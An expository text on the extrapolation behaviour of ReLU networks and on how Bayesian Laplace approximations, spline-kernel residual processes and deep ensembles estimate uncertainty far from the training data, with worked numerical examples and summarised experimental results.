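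A bias weakens the guarantee. The kernel in the earlier example includes one, and with training points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) its slope tends to 0.59, although the target's slope is 1. Filling the interval between them with more points raises the limit only to about 0.60. The bias acts as an extra feature that always equals 1, so the extended inputs (x, 1) never cover the directions in which this feature is zero or negative. The effect fades when the data spread is large compared with this constant. With points at −10 and 10, the slope tends to 0.96.

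Xu and colleagues connected the condition to spurious correlations. If all the camels in the training images are in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly when a camel appears elsewhere.

### Tests on trained networks

To test for immediate linearity, Xu and colleagues trained networks of finite width on four kinds of non-linear function: quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the inputs). The inputs had one, two or eight dimensions, and each network had two or four layers of 64, 128 or 512 units. The learning rate, batch size, optimiser and starting weights also varied. For each of more than 2,000 combinations, they drew 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions, from the edge of the training data to ten times the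 training range beyond it.

Fit was measured by R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the line explains. According to the paper's main text, R² was always above 0.99; according to the appendix, it was above 0.99 in more than 96% of results. A line fitted to x² over such a stretch has an R² of about 0.96, and a line fitted to √x about 0.98, so a value above 0.99 shows that the networks did not continue these curves. It is less informative about the exact position of the last kink, because a prediction whose slope halves a tenth of the way along the stretch still has an R² of 0.997. The results support the claim that predictions are linear from near the edge of the data, relative to the width of the training range, but they do not rule out kinks outside that range.

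A plausible reason for the early straightening, at least with one hidden layer, is that a bend outside the data does not reduce the training error. A unit whose boundary lies outside the data is either off for every example or on for every example. If it is off, it receives no gradient, and its kink keeps its initial size. If it is on, it behaves like a linear unit on the data, and its kink can grow only as a by-product of fitting a linear trend.

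On the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, the networks generally failed to extrapolate, whatever the depth, width and training settings. Xu and colleagues measured this by the mean absolute percentage error on test inputs from up to ten or twenty times the training range. They selected each network by its error on held-out data from within the training range, as a practitioner without distant examples would have to.

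The L1 norm is different because it is linear along every ray from the origin, though its slope varies with direction. Some networks extrapolated it correctly, but others, with different settings, failed even in the one-input case, |x|. Rocha and colleagues describe |x| as a function that a ReLU network recovers with essentially zero error if the training interval contains its corner. They give two conditions for this. The network must be able to represent the target, and the data must determine it, which requires every corner to lie inside the training region. For example, a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth cannot continue the other forty-seven. The failures that Xu and colleagues found on |x| show that these two conditions are not enough, because training must also find the right function.

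For linear targets, Xu and colleagues used 10,000 examples with one, two or 32 inputs. The training ranges reached 5 or 10 in each direction and the test ranges 20 or 50. They compared several training distributions while leaving the test distribution unchanged:

- "All" covered every direction, and the networks extrapolated well across many settings.
- "Fix1" held the first input at 0.1. The errors were much larger, since the examples contain no information about how the output changes with that input. Linear regression would fail here too.
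- "Negd" restricted d of the inputs to negative values, and a matching set restricted inputs to positive values. These networks also often failed, although linear regression would have recovered the target from the same examples.

The success with 32 inputs is notable because 10,000 examples can include only a tiny fraction of the roughly 4.3 billion possible combinations of signs. The training distribution must cover all directions, but the sample does not need an example near each one. In a separate test of the 2d-example result, Xu and colleagues computed the infinitely wide network exactly on 100 randomly rotated training sets, and the test error was zero up to machine precision.

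The theory also suggests handling non-linear tasks by building the non-linear step into the architecture or the inputs, so that the ReLU network only has to learn a linear step. For example, finding the shortest path through a graph involves repeatedly adding an edge length to a known distance and taking the minimum over neighbours. Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which pass information along edges, on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better than networks that summed over neighbours, because their ReLU parts only had to learn addition. This approach requires knowing which non-linear step to build in, and the training data may not be enough to identify it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares models that differ only in how they transform their inputs, and finds that models with indistinguishable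 training losses can still diverge outside the training window.

### Outside the kernel regime

The theorems of Xu and colleagues assume infinite width, infinitesimal steps, squared loss and one hidden layer. Their experiments relax all of these assumptions except the squared loss, but only on synthetic functions. Classifiers usually use a different loss, so the O(1/t) rate does not automatically apply to their logits.

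Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* that the function learned by a network with one hidden layer of n units differs from an idealised smooth fit by an amount of order 1/√n. With one input, this bound holds only within the range of the data. Their version for several inputs holds on any bounded set, which can extend beyond the data but cannot include a whole ray.

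A constant kernel also means that the hidden units barely change during training. In practice, their boundaries often shift towards places where kinks reduce the error. *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) studies such feature learning in two-layer networks with one input. It uses the mean-field regime, where the output is an average over the units, so the units must move substantially to fit the data. It proves that with weight regularisation and vanishingly small noise in the gradients, training converges to a piecewise linear function with at most three kinks between neighbouring training inputs. The number of examples therefore limits the number of kinks, however many units the network has.

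This bound applies to the gaps between examples, so it does not show where the last kink outside them lies. Shevchenko and colleagues also cite earlier work by Williams and colleagues on training without regularisation, in which the kinks gather at a subset of the training inputs. If all the kinks gather there, the function is straight from the outermost example onwards, which is the strictest form of immediate linearity. Feature learning can therefore produce the behaviour that the kernel theory predicts, and more sharply, although these proofs cover only networks with a single input and one hidden layer.

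*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) keeps the kernel but follows it as it changes during training. It predicts that extrapolation fails when a test input has gradient features that the training data did not populate. This condition resembles the missing directions of Xu and colleagues, but the directions are in the space of gradients ∇f(x). In experiments on handwritten digits, training separated the classes in the training data, while digits 5 to 9, which were left out, remained entangled. On printed digits, accuracy was higher where the gradients were more similar to those of the training images. These results agree with the prediction, but they are correlations and provide no counterpart to the O(1/t) rate.

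Changes to the architecture can remove the straight line. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) reports a theorem that networks which multiply layers together can extrapolate to non-linear functions. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses the same kernel theory to prove that a single layer normalisation keeps the output of a fully trained network bounded at any distance. Rocha and colleagues cite work on image and text models whose outputs drift towards a constant as their inputs become less familiar. They therefore restrict their claim of ever-growing errors to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

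## Theory of Bayesian ReLU networks: how fast uncertainty grows with distance

The training data may leave the slope of a ReLU network beyond them undetermined, as the third output weight of the three-unit network showed. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of the possible slopes. It has a probability distribution p(θ) over its weights instead of a single setting, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. With two classes and a gap f_θ(x) between the logits, the probability of class 1 is

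p(x) = ∫ S(f_θ(x)) p(θ) dθ, where S(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Far from the data, this average becomes a vote among draws of the weights, as it does among several separate networks. Ignoring slopes of exactly zero, it tends to the probability that a random draw has a positive slope. The confidence therefore stays below 1 as long as slopes of both signs are possible. The size of the gap depends on the ratio of the mean slope to its standard deviation.

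### From a trained network to a distribution over weights

Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution, chosen before seeing the data, with the probability of the training labels under each setting of the weights. The result is the posterior distribution. For a large network the exact calculation is intractable, so the Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution in its place:

1. Training finds the weights μ with the highest posterior density. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ₀² for each weight corresponds to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.
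2. Close to μ, the negative logarithm of the posterior is roughly a quadratic bowl. Its curvature matrix is H + I/σ₀², where H comes from the training data and I/σ₀² from the prior.
3. The Gaussian with the same bowl has mean μ and covariance Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹.

In a direction where the data contribute curvature λ, the variance is σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²λ). This is close to 1/λ when the data determine the weights tightly in that direction, which makes λ large, and equals the prior variance σ₀² when the data carry no information about it, so that λ is zero.

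The method works on an already trained network. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) stresses that it is only a local estimate around one solution. The true posterior may have many separate peaks. The full covariance matrix has one row for every weight, so it is unmanageable for large networks. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the most practical versions treat only the last layer as uncertain.

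There are two ways to turn uncertain weights into uncertain predictions, both of which the software library *laplax* (2025) offers. One is to draw many settings of the weights and run the network with each. The other is to linearise the network around μ:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_μ(x) + d·(θ − μ),

where d is the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights. The gap is then Gaussian, with mean m = f_μ(x) and variance v = dᵀΣd. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this with sampling, which passes the same weights through the original non-linear network. The choice matters in practice. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes severe underfitting as a known problem of the plain Laplace approximation. It also gives the usual argument for linearising, which is that a common approximation of H already treats the network as linear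 in its weights.

The last step is to average S over the Gaussian gap. This integral has no exact formula, but S(t) is very close to Φ(√(π/8) t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Averaging Φ over a Gaussian gives Φ again with a smaller argument, and converting back gives the probit formula:

p(x) ≈ S(z), with z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v).

Uncertainty shrinks the gap but never changes its sign. The classifier therefore keeps its decision boundary and its accuracy, and only its confidence falls.

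### Why the confidence levels off

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, combined the probit formula with the ray lemma. In an outer region, the gap at αx is α(u·x) + c, where the slope vector u and the constant c depend on the weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights. The gradient of the gap is then

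d = α Jᵀx + ∇c.

The mean gap grows in proportion to α. The variance dᵀΣd is a quadratic function of α, so its square root also grows in proportion to α. Dividing the top and bottom of z by α and letting α grow leaves

z → u·x / √((π/8)(Jᵀx)ᵀΣ(Jᵀx)).

The numerator contains the mean slope along the ray and the denominator contains the slope's standard deviation, so z tends to √(8/π) ≈ 1.596 times the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation.

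The three-unit network shows this when the third unit's output weight has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 and everything else is fixed. For x > 2, the gap has mean 0.5(x − 2) and standard deviation 0.5(x − 2). Their ratio is 1, so z tends to 1.596 and the confidence to 0.83. The confidence is 0.81 at x = 10, compared with 0.98 for the fixed network, and reaches 0.83 by x = 100. Between 0 and 2 the third unit is off, so the confidence is the same as the fixed network's. The linearisation is exact here because the gap is linear in the uncertain weight. The exact limit of the confidence is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 is positive, which is 0.84. The difference of 0.01 is the error of the probit formula.

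Kristiadi and colleagues turned the limit into two upper bounds. Their Theorem 2.3 covers a Gaussian over all the weights of a two-class network:

limiting confidence ≤ S( |u| / (s_min(J) √((π/8) λ_min(Σ))) ).

Here λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction the distribution treats as most certain. The smallest singular value of J, s_min(J), measures how little the slope can respond to a change in the weights. Both u and J belong to the outer region in which the ray ends, so the bound can differ between directions. Theorem 2.4 covers a Gaussian over the last layer only, with mean μ:

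limiting confidence ≤ S( |μ| / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) ).

The earlier layers can stay fixed because they only supply features, which grow linearly along the ray. Neither theorem requires the Gaussian to come from Bayes' rule. If the network also has no biases, the confidence in the outer region rises towards its limit without exceeding it.

The bounds can be very loose. Suppose all three output weights in the example, 1, −2 and 1.5, have independent standard deviations of 0.5. Far to the right, the mean slope is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87, which gives a limit of 0.72. The last-layer bound is 0.9998 because it uses the length of the whole weight vector, 2.69, even though the weights largely cancel in the slope.

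The last-layer bound also depends little on distance. Its proof uses the inequalities |μ·φ| ≤ |μ||φ| and φᵀΣφ ≥ λ_min(Σ)|φ|², which hold for any feature vector φ, including those of the training examples. A classifier that is 99% confident on one training image therefore can't have a bound below 99%. The theorem guarantees that confidence far from the data stays below 1, but it can't show that this confidence is lower than on the data.

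The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) contains the same convergence result as Ulmer and Cinà's paper and warns against assuming that Bayesian techniques remove the problem. Its mathematics is consistent with that of Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, but the two works differ on whether a constant below 1 is good enough, which depends on how large the constant is.

### What a wider prior costs

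The simplest way to lower the constant is to raise the prior variance σ₀². Many practitioners already tune it after training, especially when they don't know the original weight decay. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence under a Laplace approximation never rises at any input as σ₀² increases. As σ₀² shrinks to zero, the confidence approaches that of the original network. However, a wide prior also lowers confidence near the training data, where high confidence may be justified.

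Choosing σ₀² by its fit to held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because those data lie close to the training examples and give no information about distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues instead chose σ₀² to give both a good fit on held-out images and high-entropy predictions on images of uniform noise, with a weight of 0.25 on the entropy.

They tested last-layer Laplace on pairs of easily confused classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The distant inputs were noise images multiplied by 100. The table gives the mean confidence in per cent.

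| Pair from | Test images, ordinary | Test images, Laplace | Distant noise, ordinary | Distant noise, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

On three of the four pairs, confidence on distant noise was within four points of the 50% minimum. Temperature scaling left it above 95% on all four. The wider prior also lowered confidence on ordinary test images by about 20 points or more. The result on distant noise is not fully independent evidence, because σ₀² was chosen partly using uniform noise.

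The theorems cover only two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested problems with more classes empirically, using noise multiplied by 2,000 as input. Last-layer Laplace lowered the mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% on CIFAR-100, but on MNIST it stayed at 99.9%. They suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small there. In the two-class formula, a confidence of 99.9% means that the mean slope is more than four times its standard deviation. A Laplace approximation over all layers, with a structured covariance that keeps some correlations between weights, lowered the confidence on MNIST to 55.6%. However, it took 151 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

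Calibration on familiar images often improved despite the lower confidence. On the full CIFAR-10 problem, last-layer Laplace reduced expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, from 13.1 to 3.6 percentage points. On MNIST the error hardly changed, going from 6.7 to 6.9. Some widening can therefore help an overconfident classifier, but it does harm once the prior is wider than the errors near the data warrant.

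*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) predicts a patient's disease stage from a brain scan, a date and earlier records. Only the date moves far from the data, because it can lie many years beyond the records while the scan features stay in their usual range. A network with fixed weights then becomes overconfident if the class logits have different slopes in time, as with the single extreme feature that Ulmer and Cinà studied.

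Their remedy was last-layer Laplace, fitted separately to each patient's history in one or two seconds. They trained on records from 2005 to 2008 and tested long-range predictions on records from 2016 to 2025. They report that it performed substantially better on this test than fixed last-layer weights, but the test had only 103 observations. As in the image experiments, Hoffmann and Klein chose the prior variance partly using data from outside the training period.

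### Variance that grows with the cube of the distance

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, who proved the two theorems, soon judged this remedy incomplete because the limiting confidence can still be high. *Fixing Asymptotic Uncertainty of Bayesian Neural Networks with Infinite ReLU Features* (2020), revised in 2021 under the title *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traces this to the form of the network. With finitely many kinks, the mean and the standard deviation of the output both grow linearly with distance, so distance cancels out of their ratio.

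For the confidence to reach one half in every direction, the variance must grow faster than the square of the distance. If it grows like α³, then z behaves like α/α^1.5 = 1/√α and tends to zero. Any power above 2 has the same effect. Cubic growth arises from a model with ReLU kinks spread evenly over the whole input line.

To derive it, place D kinks at equal intervals between 0 and L, and let

g(x) = Σ w_i ReLU(x − c_i),

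where c_i is the position of kink i. The weights w_i are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance σ²L/D. At a point x between 0 and L, only the kinks to the left of x contribute, so

Var g(x) = σ²(L/D) Σ (x − c_i)², summed over c_i < x.

As D grows, the sum becomes an integral:

Var g(x) = σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

The result no longer depends on L, so the kinks can continue forever. One factor of x comes from the number of kinks passed, which increases with distance. The other two come from the squared height that each ReLU has reached. The same integral for two points x ≤ x′ gives their covariance,

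k(x, x′) = σ²(x²x′/2 − x³/6),

which is the cubic spline kernel. A mirror-image set of ReLUs, facing left from zero, covers the negative half of the line. For inputs with several features, Kristiadi and colleagues averaged the one-dimensional kernels. They chose a sum over a product because a product would be zero whenever a single feature was zero.

Their method, the ReLU Gaussian process residual, adds a random function with this kernel to the output of a Bayesian network. The function has mean zero, so it does not change the mean logits and only adds k(x, x) to their variance. It needs no separate training. If the data lie close to the origin after shifting and scaling, the kernel is almost zero there. At x = 0.1, for instance, the added variance is 0.0003σ². The data then contain almost no information about the new function, so its posterior is almost the same as its prior.

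The theorem covers any number of classes C. Linearisation and a multi-class version of the probit formula replace each logit m_k with m_k/√(1 + (π/8)v_k) before the softmax. Along a ray, m_k grows at most like α, while v_k grows like α³, so all the shrunken logits tend to zero and every class probability tends to 1/C.

Convergence can be slow. The next table shows the three-unit example with an added spline with σ² = 0.01. At x = 2, the spline adds only 0.027 to the variance.

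| x | Fixed weight | Weight with standard deviation 0.5 | The same, plus the spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

With high-dimensional inputs such as images, an unfamiliar input may be no further from the origin than a familiar one. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also applied the kernel to the standardised values in each hidden layer, because an image with ordinary pixel values can still produce unusual values there.

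Far from the data, adding the residual process lowered confidence, as the theorem predicts. With noise images multiplied by 2,000, three Bayesian methods had mean confidences between 46% and 65% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Adding the residual process reduced these to between 22% and 30%. The theoretical limit for ten classes is 10%. The gap is probably due to sampling, because the predictions were averages of ten random draws, and so far from the data each draw gives nearly all its probability to one class. If each draw picks one of ten equally likely classes, the most-picked class gets 27.5% of the draws on average, which is exactly the mean confidence of two of the three methods on SVHN with the residual process.

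Results on unfamiliar images with normal pixel values were mixed. Kristiadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. For MNIST, adding the process to last-layer Laplace reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10 it barely changed, from 29.8% to 29.6%. Also tuning the kernel on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2%, but raised the calibration error on familiar images from 2.8 to 12.5 percentage points. They called this loss slight, which understates it in this case. A single variance setting per layer can't give unfamiliar images high variance and familiar ones low variance if the two lie close together.

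### Why infinite width is not enough

The spline model has infinitely many ReLUs, and so does an infinitely wide network with random weights, which is also a Gaussian process. Yet its variance grows only quadratically. Take one input and the function

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i ReLU(w_i x + b_i),

where all the a_i, w_i and b_i are independent standard normal variables. For any fixed x, the sum w_i x + b_i is normal with mean 0 and variance x² + 1. ReLU deletes its negative half, so the average square that remains is half as large, and

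Var f(x) = (x² + 1)/2.

The network differs from the spline model in where its kinks are. Unit i has its kink at −b_i/w_i, and *Knots in random neural networks* (2018) gives the density of these positions as 1/(π(1 + x²)), the standard Cauchy distribution. For other standard deviations of the weights and biases, *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) shows that the distribution's width is the bias's standard deviation divided by the weight's. In the standard case, half of the kinks lie between −1 and 1, about 94% lie between −10 and 10, and only 2.9% lie between 10 and 100. In the spline model, the interval from 10 to 100 contains nine times as many kinks as the interval from 0 to 10.

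The distant kinks also tend to change the slope less. A unit can switch far from zero only if its input weight is small compared with its bias, and a small input weight means a small change of slope. On average, the squared change of slope at a kink at position c is proportional to 1/(1 + c²), so at c = 10 it is about a hundredth of its value at zero. The total squared slope of the units that are on therefore approaches a fixed number, and the variance approaches that number times x². In the spline model, the total keeps growing with x, so the variance grows as x³.

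Conditioning a Gaussian process on data never raises its variance, so training data can't add the missing growth. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore considered the infinite-width ReLU kernel unsuitable for guaranteeing uniform confidence. Related kernels that use a higher power of the activation function grow faster than quadratically, but they don't describe ReLU units.

### Knowledge or prior?

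The modeller can choose how fast uncertainty grows, and in the three-unit example the growth reflects nothing in the data. No training example switches the third unit on, so the data contribute no curvature to its output weight, and the weight's Laplace variance is exactly the prior variance σ₀². The standard deviation of 0.5 was therefore a free choice. With σ₀ = 0.1 the confidence levels off at 0.9997, and with σ₀ = 2 it levels off at 0.60.

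Even the mean of 1.5 is arbitrary, because training without weight decay leaves this weight at its initial value. With the same training data, weight decay would pull it to zero. The slope beyond x = 2 would then be −1, and with σ₀ = 0.5 the confidence would level off at 0.96 in favour of the other class.

Different weights can describe the same function, a further difficulty that *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* raises for Laplace approximations in general. Doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weight changes no prediction. But it does change the gradients with respect to those weights, so the same prior variance can give a different uncertainty for the same function.

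Regression tests of the residual process show the prior's influence on real data. Kristiadi and colleagues used four unrelated datasets, on housing, concrete, energy and wine, with random test points about 2,000 standard deviations away. A standard Gaussian process gave error bars between 1.0 and 3.1 at those points. Adding the spline with σ² = 0.001 raised them to between 1,931 and 1,974 on all four datasets. The spline formula alone gives a typical value of about 2,060 at that distance, regardless of the data. Near the training data, adding the spline left the error bars unchanged to within rounding on three datasets and raised them by 0.003 on the fourth.

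Kristiadi and colleagues argue that the method represents ignorance as it should. Training moves a finite network's kinks to where the data are, which leaves none to represent what the function might do elsewhere. If training included extra kinks far from the data, they would receive almost no gradient and would stay at their prior values. Adding their variance therefore approximates a full Bayesian calculation, of which an ordinary network does only part. In classification, the limiting confidence of 1/C also doesn't depend on σ², which only affects how far from the data the confidence gets close to that limit.

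That defence shows that the calculation follows from its prior, but not that the prior is right. A prior with Cauchy-distributed kinks, as in a wide random network, is equally legitimate and leads to quadratic growth. We can't use any finite training set to tell which prior is right far outside its range. For the classifier of cheap and expensive houses, a prior that favours rising prices would do better than one that forces equal confidence in both classes at 900 square metres. Cubic growth suits a system that should always raise an alarm on distant inputs, but its error bars there are not estimates of the actual error.

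A weight distribution that doesn't depend on the training data can also cap the confidence. When Kristiadi and colleagues gave the last layer an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction and uses no information from the training labels, the confidence far from the data again settled at a constant below 1. Near the data, however, the predictions lost their structure. The Laplace approximation did better there because its covariance contains the curvature H. The training data therefore affect the uncertainty mainly near the data, and in the directions of weight space that they constrain.

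One response is to state the prior over functions, which people can judge. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) considers it virtually impossible to choose a sensible prior over weights, and instead uses a Gaussian process prior over the network's outputs. A scientist can then specify directly how smooth or periodic the function should be. The method works best when the scientist has such knowledge. For images and other high-dimensional inputs, *FSP-Laplace* leaves open how to find a good prior over functions.

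## Ensembles: what the disagreement of separately trained networks measures

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2016 as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The average of the networks' outputs is the prediction, and their spread is used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. In regression, each network often also predicts the variance of the noise in the outcome. The total variance is then the variance of the networks' predictions plus the average of their predicted noise variances.

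An ensemble relies on its networks agreeing where the data constrain them and disagreeing elsewhere. For ReLU networks, the linear outer pieces limit how fast that disagreement can grow with distance from the data.

### How fast the spread can grow

Let t be the distance along a ray that leaves the data. Beyond its last kink, member m predicts c_m + s_m t. Once t has passed the last kink of every member, the variance of their predictions is

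Var(c) + 2t Cov(c, s) + t² Var(s),

where the variances and the covariance are taken across the members. The spread is the square root of this expression. Over each further unit of distance it rises by at most the standard deviation of the slopes, and far out it approaches that rate. If all the slopes agree, the spread stays constant at any distance. It can even shrink for a while, because lines that start apart may converge before they cross.

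Suppose three members extend beyond the data from a common point with slopes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while the true function continues as 0.5t + 0.05t².

| t | Average prediction | Truth | Error | Spread | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |

The spread here uses the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of members. At t = 2 it matches the error. By t = 20 the spread has grown tenfold and the error a hundredfold, so the ensemble is overconfident by a factor of ten. A band of two spreads on either side of the average runs from 6 to 14, but the true value is 30. Adding members wouldn't help, because a larger ensemble only estimates the standard deviation of the slopes more precisely.

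The growing overconfidence depends on the target function being curved. If the function continued as a straight line with slope 0.7, the error would be 0.2t and the spread 0.1t, so the error would be twice the spread at every distance. Whether an ensemble's spread grows in proportion to its error therefore depends on the target function beyond the data, where the members have no training examples.

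### Where the disagreement comes from

In an infinitely wide network, the neural tangent kernel fixes how training carries corrections from the data to other inputs. Let f₀ be the random function that a member computes before training, and let q(x) be the row of weights K(x, X)K_train⁻¹, where X stands for the training inputs. After training, the member predicts

f(x) = q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X)].

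The term q(x)Y is the same for every member. The bracket contains what is left of the starting function after training has corrected it at the data, and it differs between members. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the resulting variance:

Var f(x) = C(x, x) + q(x)C(X, X)q(x)ᵀ − 2q(x)C(X, x).

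Here C is the covariance of the starting function. The labels Y do not appear, so in this limit the spread depends on the training inputs and how the networks start, but not on the values they were fitted to.

For example, suppose the random network with standard normal weights from the previous section is trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1, which fit both x² and |x|. Training reduces the standard deviation of the slope far from the data from 0.71 to 0.38. At x = 10, the average prediction is 8.1 and the spread is 3.4. If the target is |x|, the error is 1.9, or about half a spread. If the target is x², the error is 92, or 27 spreads. Any other three labels at these inputs would give the same spread.

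At finite width, the kernel is random too, because it depends on each member's starting weights. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore split the variance of networks trained in the linearised regime into several parts:

- V_a comes from the random starting function, with the kernel held at its average. It has the same form as the infinite-width variance and does not vanish as the width h grows.
- V_c comes from the random kernel alone. It is approximately the variance of the predictions when every member starts from zero. The training labels do enter here.
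- V_i comes from the interaction of the two sources of randomness.
- A covariance term and a small remainder complete the sum.

V_c, V_i and the covariance term shrink in proportion to 1/h, and the remainder shrinks like 1/h².

To see the parts separately, Kobayashi and colleagues arranged training points in a star shape on a plane, with a target of 1 for one group and −1 for the other. They trained 300 linearised ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units. V_a followed the distance to the data points, V_c followed the angle to them, and V_i depended on both. The unmodified ensemble showed all three patterns superimposed. An input far from the data can therefore have a small V_c if it lies in a similar direction.

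The dependence on angle alone is an approximation for short inputs. In the calculation with a single training point, it holds when the inputs are much shorter than √d, where d is the number of input features. For longer inputs, length also matters. Far along a ray, V_c can grow with the square of the distance, as the variance of any set of straight lines can.

Ordinary training is not linearised, so these parts could disappear in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, for one hidden layer, the difference between ordinary and linearised training is at most of the same order as V_c and V_i. The proof assumes that the kernel's change during training shrinks like 1/h, which experiments support but nobody has proved. On 500 MNIST images, the kernel's relative change fell from 0.22 at width 512 to 0.037 at width 4,096. The proof also requires an activation function whose slope changes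 gradually, which excludes ReLU. They used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, for their tests on images.

In those tests, they removed one source of randomness at a time and measured how well the spread separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a larger spread than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the scores for ensembles of five networks trained on the full datasets.

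| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Random starting function only | Random kernel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |

Removing the kernel's randomness improved detection on MNIST but worsened it on CIFAR-10, where the score for house numbers fell below chance. With a much larger network on CIFAR-10, subtracting the starting function improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, although Kobayashi and colleagues used a lenient threshold of p < 0.2 for these comparisons. No single part of the spread was best for detecting unfamiliar images in every case. The results show that randomness present before training still affects the disagreement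 after the training loss has fallen almost to zero.

### Disagreement as an effect of limited width

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) argue in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that the spread of an ensemble's predictions measures how much a prediction would change if the network had more units. If the spread depends on the networks' starting weights, it may not measure missing knowledge.

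They study random-feature models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Each member has its own D random features, with D larger than the number of training examples N. Among the output weights that fit the data exactly, training picks those with the smallest norm. If the average member h equals the infinitely wide model h_∞, then

Var h(x) = E[(h(x) − h_∞(x))²].

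The variance is then the expected squared change from replacing a member with an infinitely wide one.

To compare h with h_∞, Dern and colleagues split each feature's value at the test input into two parts. The first is the best linear prediction from the feature's values at the training inputs, and it reproduces h_∞ exactly. The second is the remainder, whose contribution they argue averages to zero. This holds for Gaussian features because the remainder is independent of the values at the training inputs. Their theorem extends the result to any features that satisfy two mild conditions.

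A small example shows that those conditions are not enough for exact equality. Take one training example with label 1. Let each random feature equal 1 or 2 there, with equal probability, and let its value at the test input be the square of that number. The infinitely wide model predicts 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. A member with two features predicts 1, 1.8 or 2, depending on the draw, and the average is 1.65. The gap between 1.65 and 1.8 arises because the remainder is uncorrelated with the training value but still depends on it. This gap shrinks like 1/D, faster than the spread, which shrinks like 1/√D. Interpreting the spread as an effect of limited width is therefore still a good approximation when each member has many more features than there are training examples.

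With Gaussian features, the spread also has a Bayesian meaning. The variance is then

Var h(x) = r²(x) ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1),

where r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the same kernel, and ‖h_∞‖ is the norm of h_∞ that belongs to that kernel. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Gaussian process does. ReLU features are not Gaussian. With fewer inputs than training examples, a feature's values at the data can determine its weights and thus its value everywhere else. With six training points and 200 ReLU features per member, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed substantially across the input range.

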